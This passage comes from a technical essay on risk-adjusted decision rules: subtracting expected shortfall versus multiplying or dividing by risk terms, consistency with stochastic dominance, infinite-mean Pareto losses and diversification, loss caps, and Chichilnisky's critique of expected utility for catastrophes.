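The five conditions do not guarantee a sensible ranking either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 100, and otherwise nothing, cannot be worse than nothing. But its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 3.16, so subtracting a tenth of the standard deviation gives −0.216. Han and colleagues point out that scores based on the standard deviation or the variance have this flaw. J does not, because the gap between the mean and the average of the worst cases cannot exceed the gap between the mean and the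 very worst case. For this gamble, the 1% expected shortfall is zero and J is 0.1.

### Multipliers that move with the zero

A multiplier can avoid the arbitrary-zero problem if it changes by the right amount whenever the zero does. Gul and Pesendorfer (2023), in *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory*, study preferences that rank options the same way when the zero and unit of utility change. They assume that the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and favour options with better odds of good outcomes. They prove that expected utility times a discount can represent any such preference. The discount depends on the Lorenz curve of the option's utilities, which shows what share of the total comes from the lowest outcomes. This requires non-negative utilities, which the theory sets between 0 and 1.

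The simplest case is Sheshinski's 1972 measure of social welfare, which multiplies average income by one minus the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. To apply it to options A and B, we first add 1,000 to every utility so that none is negative. The mean is then 1,010 for A and 1,010.988 for B. The Gini index is 0 for A and about 0.001 for B, which lowers B's score to 1,009.977, just below A's 1,010. If we add another 1,000, B's mean rises to 2,010.988 but its Gini index falls to about 0.0005, so B scores 2,009.977 and A scores 2,010, the same 0.023 lead for A as before.

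The lead stays the same because the multiplication hides a subtraction. The Gini index is half the average gap between two independent draws, divided by the mean. Multiplying it by the mean cancels the division and leaves a deduction of 1.011, whatever the zero. Gul and Pesendorfer impose a "mixture condition" that secures the same cancellation for every discount in their theory. If an option has mean μ and discount δ, adding c to every outcome changes the discount to

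1 − (1 − δ) × μ / (μ + c).

Multiplying the adjusted risk discount by the new mean, μ + c, gives μ + c − (1 − δ)μ, so the deduction is still (1 − δ)μ. Multiplying by a risk discount is therefore defensible when it amounts to subtraction, which isn't the case for a fixed multiplier such as 0.9.

### The risk weight at which A overtakes B

How large must the risk weight be before J prefers the sure 10? A's expected shortfall is −10, so J(A) = 10 + 10λ. For B, J(B) = 10.988 − 89.2λ. The two are equal when

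99.2λ = 0.988, or λ ≈ 0.00996.

The rule favors B below that weight and A above it. The weight is small because the options differ by 99.2 units in expected shortfall but by less than one unit in expected utility. Being willing to give up a hundredth of a unit of expected utility to avoid each unit of shortfall is enough to reject B. If the disaster were half as likely, B's expected utility would be 11.494 and its shortfall 38.6, and the risk weight would have to exceed about 0.031 to reject B.

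These thresholds do not depend on the scale of utility. Multiplying every outcome by five multiplies both 99.2 and 0.988 by five, and adding a constant to every outcome changes neither. Two analysts who use different scales can therefore compare their values of λ directly.

### Subtraction as a change of probabilities

A risk weight is easier to interpret as a change in how much each case counts. Let q be the tail fraction, here 1%, T the average utility over the worst fraction q, and R the average over the rest. Then E[X] = qT + (1 − q)R, and since ES(X) = −T,

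J = (q + λ)T + (1 − q)R.

The two weights add up to 1 + λ. Dividing by that total, which is the same for every option and so leaves the ranking alone, gives

J / (1 + λ) = [(q + λ) / (1 + λ)] × T + [(1 − q) / (1 + λ)] × R.

The weights now add up to one, so this is an ordinary average under altered probabilities. With λ = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the worst 1% of cases get a weight of 0.11 / 1.1, or 10%, so each counts for ten times its probability. The other 99% get a weight of 0.99 / 1.1, or 90%, so each counts for about 0.91 times its probability.

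For B the result is 0.1 × (−89.2) + 0.9 × 12 = 1.88, and for A it is 10. Dividing J by 1 + λ also puts it back on the original scale, where the score of a sure amount is that amount, so at this risk weight B is as good as a sure 1.88.

Multiplying B's expected utility by 0.9 shrinks the contributions of the disaster and the ordinary outcome by the same proportion. Subtracting a tail term instead scales up the probabilities of the tail outcomes and slightly reduces the others so that the total is still one. The size of the harm is unchanged, so a worse disaster always brings a larger deduction.

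J / (1 + λ) is a blend of the plain average, with weight 1 / (1 + λ), and the tail average, with weight λ / (1 + λ). Han and colleagues derive the same blend for any risk measure of this type. They also recall the standard result that expected shortfall is the largest expected loss possible when the probabilities can be changed but no case can end up with more than 1/q times its original probability.

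The altered probabilities depend on the option being scored, so they are not a new set of beliefs. Suppose an earthquake would ruin one project and a flood would ruin another. J gives more weight to the earthquake in the first project's score and to the flood in the second's, so no single pessimistic forecast would produce both scores. J belongs to the rank-dependent family of theories, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank from worst to best.

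### Ratios of reward to risk

Finance has long used division to adjust for risk. The Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe proposed in 1966, divides an investment's average return above that of a riskless asset by the standard deviation of its returns. Smetters and Zhang (2013), in *A Sharper Ratio*, explain that when returns are normally distributed, the fund with the highest ratio is best for every investor, whatever her wealth or attitude to risk, so a fund manager can pick investments without knowing anything about the clients. They show that the ratio also ranks funds correctly for some other families of symmetric distributions.

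Outside those families, the ratio can rank a plainly worse option higher. For example, one investment might have an excess return of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and another 1 or 10. The second is at least as good for anyone who prefers more, a relation known as first-order stochastic dominance. But the first has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for a ratio of 3, while the second has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, for a ratio of only 1.22. The second ratio is lower because raising the higher return from 2 to 10 multiplies the standard deviation by nine but the mean by less than four.

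The same fault appears with less extreme numbers. Smetters and Zhang give an example by Hodges in which two assets each have seven possible excess returns, from −25% upwards. The assets are identical except that the best return, which has a probability of 1%, is 35% for one and 45% for the other. The Sharpe ratio is 0.500 for the worse asset and 0.493 for the better one. Smetters and Zhang call it misguided to seek very high Sharpe ratios as a margin of safety in case returns are not normal, as some investors do, because options and other derivatives make it easy to build a dominated portfolio with a high ratio.

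A different measure of spread would not help. Cheridito and Kromer, in *Reward–risk ratios*, show that every ratio of reward to deviation can rank a dominated option higher. One can see why by taking a payoff of 1 + tZ, where Z is an uncertain gain that is never negative and t is a positive number. Raising t improves some outcomes and worsens none. But if D is the measure of deviation, the ratio is

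(1 + t × E[Z]) / (t × D(Z)) = 1 / (t × D(Z)) + E[Z] / D(Z),

which always falls as t rises. With Z equal to 0 or 1 at even odds, t = 1 and t = 9 give the two investments above.

Ratios, like multipliers, can favor the riskier option when the value being adjusted is negative. An average excess return of −10 gives a ratio of −2 when the standard deviation is 5 and −0.5 when it is 20, so the riskier investment looks better. Smetters and Zhang therefore restrict the familiar form of the ratio to nonnegative averages.

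The choice of zero can cause trouble here as well. Some ratios replace the riskless rate with a fixed target, and *Coherent portfolio performance ratios* (2021) objects that a manager can then change the ratio just by changing how much of the portfolio is riskless. Suppose the riskless return is 2, the target is 0, and a risky fund returns 7 on average with a standard deviation of 10. The fund alone has a ratio of 7/10, or 0.7. A half-and-half mix with the riskless asset has a ratio of 4.5/5, or 0.9, although the manager has not found a better investment. If the target equals the riskless return, the ratio is 0.5 for both.

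### Acceptability indices

A ratio can respect dominance if its denominator is a risk measure that obeys the translation rule. Suppose swapping A for B gains 2 units with probability 0.999 and loses 1,010 otherwise. The swap has an average of 0.988 and an expected shortfall of 99.2. Their ratio is 0.00996, which is also the risk weight at which A overtakes B. The two match because J for the swap is positive exactly when λ is below E[X] / ES(X). With J, we fix the risk weight and check whether a deal is acceptable, while the ratio is the highest risk weight at which it would be. Improving an outcome can never lower the numerator or raise the denominator, so as long as both are positive, the ratio never ranks a dominated deal above the one that dominates it.

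Cherny and Madan (2009), in *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, developed this idea into a general theory of acceptability indices. Kováčová, Rudloff and Cialenco (2020), in *Acceptability Maximization*, set out its axioms. Better outcomes must not lower the index. If two positions reach a given level, so must any mixture of them. Multiplying a position by a positive number must leave the index unchanged, and a technical condition governs limits. Cherny and Madan proved that an index with no upper bound satisfies these axioms only if it has the form

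α(X) = the largest x for which ρ_x(X) ≤ 0,

where the ρ_x are risk measures that become stricter as x rises. Each of them obeys the translation rule, scales with its argument, respects dominance and never penalises diversification. The index is therefore the amount of stress on the probabilities that a position can withstand before its expected value turns negative. For the swap from A to B, the limit is the break-even probability found earlier, about 1.98 times the stated one.

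Another index in the family varies the width of the tail instead of the risk weight. The swap's average outcome is slightly positive over the worst 51% of cases but slightly negative over the worst 50%, so the swap passes only with a very wide tail. To find the position with the highest index, Kováčová and colleagues choose a stress level, minimise the corresponding risk measure, and raise or lower the level according to the sign of the result. In effect, they maximise a ratio-like score by minimising a series of translation-invariant risk measures.

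These indices apply to gains and losses relative to making no trade, so the arbitrary zero does not undermine them, and they are a sound measure of how robust a deal is. Pézier, in *Rationalization of investment preference criteria*, nevertheless rejects most measures of this kind, including "coherent" ones, because no sensible utility function would give the same rankings. He prefers to calculate the sure return that an investor would consider as good as the investment. His objection applies equally to J if curved utility already captures everything that matters about risk, as defenders of expected utility maintain.

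For decisions about catastrophes, a more practical limitation is that a scale-invariant index cannot be used to decide how much exposure to take. If the swap is made ten times larger, it gains 20 or loses 10,100. The average and the expected shortfall both grow tenfold, so the ratio is still 0.00996, but J with a risk weight of 0.02 falls from about −1 to about −10. The Sharpe ratio has the same limitation, and for investors Smetters and Zhang regard the amount of exposure as a separate decision that depends on the client.

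J deals with this only partly. Because J scales with the stakes, the best size for an adjustable gamble is either zero or the largest available. With a risk weight of 0.005, the swap scores 0.492 and the tenfold version 4.92, so the largest size is best. With a weight of 0.02, the best size is zero. For an intermediate size to be best, either utility or the penalty must grow out of proportion to the stakes. Utility may be curved, so that ten times the money brings less than ten times the benefit, or the penalty may grow faster than the stakes. If the score is the mean minus λ times the variance v, the best size for a gamble with a positive mean m is m / (2λv), but the rule is no longer invariant to rescaling.

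In *Star-shaped acceptability indexes*, Righi (2021) abandons scale invariance because large positions are harder to sell, so doubling a holding can more than double its risk. He requires only that enlarging a position never raise its acceptability. Such an index can therefore penalise size, unlike the Sharpe ratio and the indices of Cherny and Madan.

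## Which tail-risk term to subtract

The conditions that lead to a subtracted risk term do not determine which risk measure to subtract. J uses expected shortfall, but analysts also use variance, semideviations, value at risk and the entropic measure. The choice can change the ranking.

A usable tail-risk term must be finite for the heavy-tailed losses that motivate the penalty, and subtracting it must never rank an option below one that the option stochastically dominates. None of these terms fully meets both requirements. The terms most sensitive to extreme losses are infinite for the most distributions, and the only term that is always finite ignores how bad the worst cases are.

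### Variance and the free gain

A rule that subtracts the variance can reject a free gain, even though accepting the gain dominates refusing it. A 1% chance of gaining 100 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99, so with risk weight λ it scores 1 − 99λ, against 0 for refusing. The rule rejects it whenever λ is above about 0.0101.

Reducing the weight doesn't solve this, because at any positive weight the rule still rejects the gamble if the prize is large enough. If the prize is 10,000 instead of 100, the mean is 100 and the variance is 990,000, so the rule rejects the gamble at a weight just above 0.0001. This happens because a gain far above the mean adds as much to the variance as an equally distant loss.

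*From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1997) explains why this fault rarely shows in ordinary finance. When returns are symmetric, subtracting the standard deviation with a weight below 1 is consistent with dominance. The limit is tighter for asymmetric returns. If no outcome lies more than h standard deviations above its mean, weights below 1/h are consistent with dominance. Stock portfolios have a modest h. The paper cites a 1972 comparison of over 900 portfolios in which the mean-variance rule and stochastic dominance mostly agreed, except that the mean-variance rule kept some low-return, low-variance portfolios that dominance eliminated. The free gain of 100 lies 9.95 standard deviations above its mean, which limits the weight on the standard deviation to about 0.1, and rarer prizes lower the limit further.

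### Semideviations and the limit of 1

A semideviation counts only outcomes below the mean. The absolute semideviation is the average amount by which utility falls short of its mean, with outcomes above the mean counted as zero. The standard semideviation squares those shortfalls, averages them and takes the square root.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's main theorem concerns second-order dominance. An option's average shortage at a target is the average amount by which it falls short of that target, counting zero when it reaches it. One option dominates another to the second order if its average shortage is no greater than the other's at every target. The theorem is that if X dominates Y in this sense, X's mean is at least as high as Y's, and X's mean minus its semideviation is at least as high as Y's mean minus its semideviation.

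The proof for the absolute semideviation is short. Let S(η) be the average shortage below a target η, m the mean and d the semideviation.

1. The semideviation is the shortage when the target is the mean, so d_X = S_X(m_X).
2. When the target is very high, almost every outcome falls short of it, and S(η) approaches η − m. If X has no greater shortage than Y at such targets, m_X must be at least m_Y.
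3. Raising the target by one unit raises the average shortage by at most one unit. Therefore S_Y(m_X) ≤ d_Y + (m_X − m_Y).
4. By dominance, S_X(m_X) ≤ S_Y(m_X). Combining this with the previous steps gives d_X ≤ d_Y + (m_X − m_Y), or m_X − d_X ≥ m_Y − d_Y.

For a risk weight λ between 0 and 1, the score m − λd equals (1 − λ) × m + λ × (m − d). X scores at least as high as Y on both m and m − d, so it scores at least as high on their weighted average. The proof for the standard semideviation follows the same plan but compares areas under the curve of S.

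The limit of 1 on the weight λ cannot be raised. The free 1% chance of 100 has an absolute semideviation of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so its score is 1 − 0.99λ. Refusing it scores 0. At a weight of 1 the gamble scores 0.01, and at 1.02 its score is negative. With a smaller chance of winning, the score turns negative at a weight even closer to 1.

A semideviation can be consistent with dominance and still be a poor measure of tail risk. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare an even chance of gaining or losing 20 with a gamble that gains 1,000 with probability 1%, loses 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise pays nothing. Both have a mean of 0 and an absolute semideviation of 10, so the rule ranks them equally at every weight, although the first dominates the second. For options A and B, the rule ranks the sure 10 higher only if the weight on the absolute semideviation exceeds 0.977, which is nearly the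 maximum allowed.

Raising shortfalls to a higher power makes the term more sensitive to disasters. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) extends the theorem to the semideviation of any order k, which is the k-th root of the average k-th power of the shortfalls. The limit on the weight is still 1. In the example of the 20 and the 1,000, the second-order semideviations are 14.1 and 100, and the third-order ones are 15.9 and 215. With the second-order semideviation, a weight of 0.031 is enough to rank A above B. But each increase in order requires one more finite moment, so the more sensitive versions fail sooner as tails get heavier.

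### Value at risk, expected shortfall and the entropic measure

In *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean–Risk Models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that X dominates Y to the second order exactly when, for every fraction of worst cases, the average outcome over that fraction is at least as high for X as for Y. Expected shortfall is the negative of one of those averages, so J respects second-order dominance however large the risk weight.

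J can still give a dominated option the same score as the option that dominates it, because J depends only on the overall mean and the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. Two options can match on both but differ in how widely their other outcomes vary. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński propose choosing, among tied options with the same mean, the one with the smallest average gap between two independent draws.

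Value at risk respects first-order dominance but not second-order dominance. Option B has a mean of 10.988, so everyone who dislikes risk prefers a sure 10.988 to B. But the 1% value at risk is −10.988 for the sure amount and −12 for B, so subtracting value at risk ranks B higher at every positive weight.

Value at risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are, so subtracting it can favor an option with a worse disaster. Option C, the gamble on 21.009 or −10,000, has the same mean as B and a disaster about ten times as bad. Its value at risk is −21.009, lower than B's, because its higher ordinary payoff sits at the threshold and the disaster lies beyond it. C therefore beats B by 9.009λ, a lead that grows with the weight λ placed on value at risk.

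The entropic measure depends on every outcome, with a weight that grows exponentially as utility falls:

(1/t) × ln E[e^(−tX)],

where ln is the natural logarithm and t is a positive number that sets how fast the weights grow. It obeys the translation rule. It also respects second-order dominance, because e^(−tX) falls as X rises and falls more slowly at higher values, and the average of such a function is never higher for the dominating option.

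Its drawback is that t depends on the unit of utility. If an analyst multiplies every utility by ten, she must divide t by ten to keep the same ranking. Results also change quickly with t. The sure 10 has a measure of −10. Option B's measure is −10.25 at t = 0.001, so B looks safer than the sure 10, but at t = 0.01 B's measure is 313 and it looks riskier.

### Finiteness under heavy tails

The table shows how each term performs on both tests when losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index a. "Weight up to 1" means that the rule is consistent with dominance only for risk weights of at most 1.

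| Term subtracted | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance | Finite for Pareto losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | No | No | a above 2 |
| Absolute semideviation | Weight up to 1 | Weight up to 1 | a above 1 |
| Standard semideviation | Weight up to 1 | Weight up to 1 | a above 2 |
| Value at risk | Any weight | No | Always |
| Expected shortfall | Any weight | Any weight | a above 1 |
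| Entropic measure | Any weight | Any weight | Never |

The variance and the standard semideviation require a finite second moment, while the absolute semideviation and expected shortfall require only a finite mean. Expected shortfall can therefore still be used when the tail index is between 1 and 2, where the variance is infinite. This matters for losses such as United States hurricane damages, whose variance appears to be infinite.

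The entropic measure is infinite even for quite mild power laws. With an index of 3 and t = 0.1, losses above 100 have a probability of one in a million, but e^(0.1L) is over 22,000 for all of them, so they add at least 0.022 to the average. Losses above 200 add at least 60, and losses above 300 add at least 390,000. These amounts keep growing without limit because the exponential grows faster than any power of the loss, so the average is infinite. The measure is also infinite for every other heavy-tailed loss, including the lognormal, by the moment-generating-function test described at the start.

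When the tail index is 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite too. An option that combines a fixed benefit with such a loss has an expected utility of minus infinity, so J is minus infinity whichever term is subtracted. This holds even for value at risk, which is finite. Value at risk can rank such options only if it is used without the mean.

Chen and Wang list range value at risk among the measures that remain useful for infinite-mean losses. It averages losses between two thresholds, such as those in the worst 1% but outside the worst 0.1%. For a Pareto loss with index 1 and a minimum of 1, this average is about 256. Range value at risk reflects more of the tail than value at risk does, but it too ignores how large losses are beyond its outer threshold.

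### Why convex measures become infinite

Expected shortfall and the entropic measure are convex risk measures, meaning that the risk of a mixture of two positions never exceeds the correspondingly weighted average of their separate risks, so spreading exposure is never penalized. Chen and Wang point out that convex risk measures are infinite for losses with an infinite mean.

A convex risk measure can't assign a finite risk to a loss with an infinite mean if the measure depends only on the distribution of the loss, obeys the translation rule, assigns zero risk to a sure zero, never falls when losses grow and meets a mild continuity condition. The proof starts by capping the loss at M. By convexity, the average of many independent copies of the capped loss is no riskier than a single copy. With enough copies, the average settles at the mean of the capped loss, so the risk of a single copy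 is at least that mean. The uncapped loss is never smaller than the capped one, so its risk is also at least the capped mean, for every M. If the uncapped loss has an infinite mean, the capped mean grows without limit as M rises, so the measured risk can't be finite.

This means J cannot be used to rank some options even when the comparison is easy. Suppose one option loses L and another loses 2L, where L follows a Pareto distribution with tail index 1. The first option loses less in every case, but J is minus infinity for both.

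Chen and Wang suggest a way around this for some pairs of losses. An analyst can take the difference between the two losses at each quantile and average the differences, instead of averaging each loss first. This method ranks L as better than 2L. It also agrees with first-order dominance. Chen and Wang adapt it from the "overtaking criterion" in the economics of growth.

When two losses have different tail indices, both 1 or less, however, an average of the plain differences always ranks the loss with the heavier tail as worse. Suppose one loss has index 0.5 and a minimum of 1, and another has index 0.9 and a minimum of 1,000. Their medians are 4 and about 2,160. The first loss is smaller at every quantile outside the worst 0.04%, but the differences within that 0.04% add up to infinity, so the method favours the second loss. Raising the second minimum to a million would not change the ranking.

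### Spreading infinite-mean losses

Diversifying across independent infinite-mean Pareto losses increases risk, contrary to the usual investment advice that the convexity of expected shortfall reflects. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that any weighted average of several such losses, not only the even splits discussed earlier, is worse than a single one at every threshold.

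Take two independent losses with a tail index of 1 and a minimum of 1. Someone who bears one of them in full loses more than 100 with probability 1%. Someone who bears half of each loses more than 100 when the two add up to more than 200. The chance that they add up to more than s is

2/s + 2 × ln(s − 1) / s²,

which is 1.026% for s = 200. At lower thresholds the difference is larger: the chance of losing more than 2 rises from 50% to 64%. It also grows as the tail gets heavier. With an index of 0.5, the chance of losing more than 100 rises from 10% to 14.1%.

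Chen and colleagues explain the result by two competing effects. Sharing makes each person's part of a loss smaller but exposes her to more losses. Far out in the tail, the total is nearly always dominated by one huge loss. If she bears half of it, the loss must exceed 2x instead of x for her share to exceed x, which is 2^a times less likely. But either of two losses can now be that large, so her chance of losing more than x is multiplied by about 2 / 2^a, or 2^(1 − a). Sharing therefore raises that chance when a is below 1 and lowers it when a is above 1.

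The theorem also covers catastrophes in which each loss occurs only if some rare event triggers it, and it allows certain kinds of negative dependence between the losses. For losses that are Pareto only in the tail, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* proves the inequality in the tail region, provided that the smaller losses are not too light compared with the Pareto law. It also shows that insurance companies that each hold one such loss will at most swap whole positions and will not pool them. They may still gain by passing losses to outsiders who start with none and tolerate risk better. If the losses had finite means and the companies measured risk by expected shortfall, they would share the total in proportion to their initial exposures.

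The 2025 paper by Chen, Hu and colleagues extends the comparison from one loss against many to any two portfolios. According to Chen and Wang, spreading an exposure more evenly over independent infinite-mean Pareto losses raises the chance that the total loss exceeds any given threshold, and this also holds under one specific kind of positive dependence. For gains, the same effect favors diversification, so anyone who prefers more profit to less should spread their stakes over projects with infinite-mean Pareto profits, even if they like risk. When profits have finite means, only risk-averse people have this reason to diversify.

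The result does not cover positions that can gain as well as lose. If gains and losses are symmetric and equally heavy-tailed, spreading makes both large losses and large gains more likely, so neither portfolio dominates. The result also doesn't help someone who maximises the expected value of an unbounded concave utility function, because both portfolios have an expected utility of minus infinity. Value at risk, however, correctly ranks the single loss as better at every probability level.

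Value at risk can favour concentration even when diversifying is better. Suppose each of two independent projects loses 1,000 with probability 0.6% and otherwise loses nothing. The 1% value at risk of either project alone is 0. With half of each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1.2%, so the value at risk rises to 500. The mean loss is the same, and everyone who dislikes risk prefers the split. Expected shortfall correctly favours the split, falling from 600 to 502.

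### Capping the losses

The usual repair for an infinite mean is to cap losses at some amount M, on the grounds that no real loss is unlimited. This makes all the terms finite, but one still has to check how much the results depend on M.

The mean of a loss that is never negative is the area under the curve P(L > x). For a Pareto law with a minimum of 1 and a cap at M, the area is 1 up to the minimum, plus the integral of x^(−a) from 1 to M. This gives

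- 1 + ln M when a = 1,
- 2 × √M − 1 when a = 0.5.

The same method gives the capped expected shortfall, starting from the value at risk.

| Tail index a | Mean, cap of a million | Mean, cap of a trillion | 1% ES, cap of a million | 1% ES, cap of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 28.6 | 1,021 | 2,403 |
| 0.5 | 1,999 | 1,999,999 | 190,000 | 199,990,000 |

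With an index of 1.5, the cap has little effect on the mean. With an index of 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds 2.3 to the mean. With an index of 0.5, each tenfold increase multiplies the mean by about 3.2, so the mean is determined mostly by the choice of cap.

Suppose an activity brings a sure benefit of 20 and a loss with index 1. Its expected utility is 5.2 if the cap is a million and −8.6 if the cap is a trillion, and it turns negative at a cap of about 178 million. Subtracting expected shortfall makes the choice of cap more important. At a risk weight of 0.01, each case in the worst 1% counts twice in J, so raising the cap lowers J by twice as much as it lowers expected utility. The activity then stops being worthwhile at a cap of about 90,000.

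If one loss is never larger than another, it ranks at least as well under any shared cap M, so L never ranks below 2L. But when the tails differ in heaviness, the order can depend on the cap. With a cap of 10,000, a loss with index 0.5 and a minimum of 1 has a lower capped mean than a loss with index 1 and a minimum of 100 (199 against 561). With a cap of a million, it has a higher one (1,999 against 1,021). The order changes at a cap of about 181,000.

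So the answer depends on the cap when credible values of M lie on both sides of such a break-even point. For deaths, the world population sets a fixed cap, although the average still depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the death toll rises toward it. For money, the cap is much less certain, and a bound on utility raises the same difficulty.

A cap also brings back the conflict over diversification. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* shows that if the caps are high enough, spreading capped losses still raises value at risk. With two losses of index 1 capped at a million, bearing half of each instead of one in full raises the 1% value at risk from 100 to 102.6. But the capped losses have a finite mean, so everyone who dislikes risk now prefers the split. Splitting also lowers the 1% expected shortfall from 1,021 to 955.

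Splitting the exposure makes the total loss more likely to exceed any given level up to 500,000. Its whole advantage comes from totals above 500,000, a level that a single loss reaches with a probability of two in a million. An analyst who subtracts expected shortfall would therefore split the exposure because of events that she will almost certainly never observe and whose size depends mainly on the cap she chose.

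## Whether expected utility ignores catastrophes or is swamped by them

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n coins. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2^n, so each possible length of the game adds one coin to the average prize, and the average is infinite. Yet few people would pay much to play. The prize has a tail index of 1, since the chance of winning at least x is 2/x for every possible prize x.

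Bernoulli instead averaged the logarithm of the prize. The result is the logarithm of 4, so the game is worth four coins to a player who owns nothing else. But larger prizes bring the problem back. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits Karl Menger with showing in 1934 that every unbounded utility function has its own version of the game, with prizes whose utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on.

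With its signs reversed, the St. Petersburg game describes a catastrophe with utility losses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, at probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and its expected utility is minus infinity. A lower bound on utility rules this out, but under that assumption expected utility can be criticized for the opposite reason. *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (Chichilnisky, 2000) assumes that utility is bounded and concludes that expected utility neglects rare catastrophes. Weitzman lets utility fall without limit and finds that rare catastrophes can outweigh everything else.

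### Insensitivity to small probabilities

Chichilnisky calls a ranking insensitive to small-probability events if, whenever it puts option X above option Y, there is some positive probability ε such that X still ranks above Y after any change to their outcomes on events with a total probability below ε. The value of ε may depend on X and Y.

Her proof that expected utility is insensitive in this sense takes four steps.

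1. Let K be the largest size that utility can have, positive or negative, and let δ be the gap by which X's expected utility exceeds Y's.
2. A change of outcome can move utility from K to −K at most, a distance of 2K. Changes on events with a total probability below ε therefore move each option's expected utility by less than 2Kε.
3. Set ε = δ / (6K). Each expected utility then moves by less than δ/3.
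4. Even if X falls and Y rises, X stays ahead by more than δ/3.

Option B, for example, beats option A by 0.988. If utility always lies between −1,000 and 1,000, the threshold is 0.988/6,000, or about one in 6,000. An event less likely than that cannot put A ahead, whatever its outcome. If utility could fall to minus a million, the threshold would be about one in six million.

Chichilnisky regards this as a bias against projects that prevent catastrophes. Her first example is a contested estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cost about 2% of economic value. She adds that losing all irrigation water and farm produce in the United States would lower its gross domestic product by 2.5% at most. These figures look too low because of how they measure harm. The market value of food is a poor measure of the harm of going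 without it, whether or not one then takes an average.

### A separate term for extremes

Chichilnisky proposes three axioms for ranking options:

1. The ranking is linear and continuous in the utilities of the outcomes. Two options count as close only if their utilities are close in every state of the world, apart from states with a total probability of zero.
2. The ranking is sensitive to low-probability events, which means that it is not insensitive in the sense above.
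3. The ranking is sensitive to high-probability events, so it cannot depend only on what happens in the rarest cases.

Expected utility fails only the requirement of sensitivity to low-probability events. Chichilnisky's theorem is that any ranking that satisfies all three axioms has the score

W(X) = w × E[X] + (1 − w) × Φ(X),

where the weight w lies strictly between 0 and 1 and Φ is a "purely finitely additive" measure applied to the utilities.

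Ordinary probability is countably additive, which means that if we cut an event into an endless list of separate pieces, the probabilities of the pieces add up to the probability of the whole. A finitely additive measure has to add up only when the number of pieces is finite, and a purely finitely additive one contains no countably additive part. *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky 2009) gives an example that assigns zero to every bounded set of numbers but one to the whole number line, so all the weight lies outside any bounded set, however large. If we cut the line into an endless list of bounded pieces, each piece has measure zero, although together they have measure one.

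When the states of the world are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an option's utilities approach a limit along the list, Φ can be that limit. For options without a limit, the existence of Φ depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that gives no way to calculate Φ.

A term of this kind does not track how bad or how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose state s has probability 1/2^s, and one option kills everyone in state 20, which has a probability of about one in a million. This catastrophe counts only through its probability, because a single state cannot change a limit. Another option kills everyone in every state after state 20. Together those states have exactly the same probability as state 20, but now the limit is the utility of death, which gets an extra weight of 1 − w. Expected shortfall treats the two options alike because it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes.

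If the list of states is finite, there is no limit to take. Chichilnisky accepts that her approach coincides with expected utility when no event has a probability below some fixed minimum. The only uncertainty in options A and B is whether a one-in-a-thousand disaster occurs, so the theorem does not justify subtracting anything from their expected utility.

Chichilnisky's practical examples use a different kind of term. In one, an electricity company maximises expected throughput while minimising the probability of a blackout, and she states that this criterion satisfies the axioms. But the probability of a blackout is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if there is a blackout and 0 if there isn't. Maximising expected throughput minus k times that probability is therefore the same as maximising an expected utility that drops by k at the blackout level. Throughput is bounded, so this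 utility is bounded too, and by her own proof the company's criterion is insensitive to small probabilities.

An application of the criterion to asteroids departs from the theorem in a similar way. An impact that could end humanity is assumed to happen about once in 100 million years and to cost $120 trillion a year until the Sun destroys the planet in about a billion years. The expected discounted loss is roughly $1.3 billion at a rate of 3% a year and $120 million at 10%, far less than the equivalent losses from global warming. Adding the cost of extinction with a weight of 1 in 100,000 then supports spending about 60 times as much on asteroid defence. That weight is a thousand times the annual probability of an impact, and it does not come from the theorem. A true limit over infinitely many years would be the same for every policy, because the Sun destroys the planet under all of them.

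Both examples require an extra deduction for a catastrophe that has a definite probability. The tail-penalised objective J can provide that deduction, but a purely finitely additive term cannot.

### Neglect or ordinary continuity

In Chichilnisky's proof, insensitivity means only that a small enough risk cannot outweigh a given advantage. How small depends on the pair of options, and the threshold shrinks with the gap between them, so the proof does not establish a probability below which expected utility ignores everything. If two options differ only in an event with positive probability, however small, expected utility still ranks the one with the better outcome in that event higher.

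Chichilnisky proves that insensitivity to rare events is equivalent to monotone continuity, an axiom Kenneth Arrow used in his account of choice under uncertainty. Arrow illustrated the axiom by comparing receiving nothing with receiving one cent and running a small risk of death. The axiom implies that the cent is worth the risk if the probability of death is small enough, which Arrow admitted may sound outrageous at first. Chichilnisky's alternative is that no probability of death is acceptable for a cent, although a small one may be acceptable for a billion dollars or a cure for cancer.

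People cross roads for trivial reasons, which suggests that Arrow's conclusion is less strange than it sounds. Anyone who rejects it must hold that a one-in-a-trillion risk and a risk a billion times smaller are both too large to accept for a cent. Someone can hold that view about death or extinction, but it is a much stronger claim than that expected utility gives catastrophes too little weight.

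Chichilnisky's sensitivity axiom also excludes J. With bounded utility, changes on events of total probability ε can move expected shortfall by at most 2Kε/q, where q is the tail fraction. Her proof therefore still works for J, with a threshold of

δ / [6K × (1 + λ/q)],

where δ is now the gap in J. With a risk weight λ of 0.1 and a tail fraction of 1%, the threshold is 11 times smaller than the one for expected utility with the same gap, but it is still above zero. A rule that penalised the worst possible outcome regardless of its probability would pass the sensitivity test. It would not be linear, however, so it would fail her first axiom.

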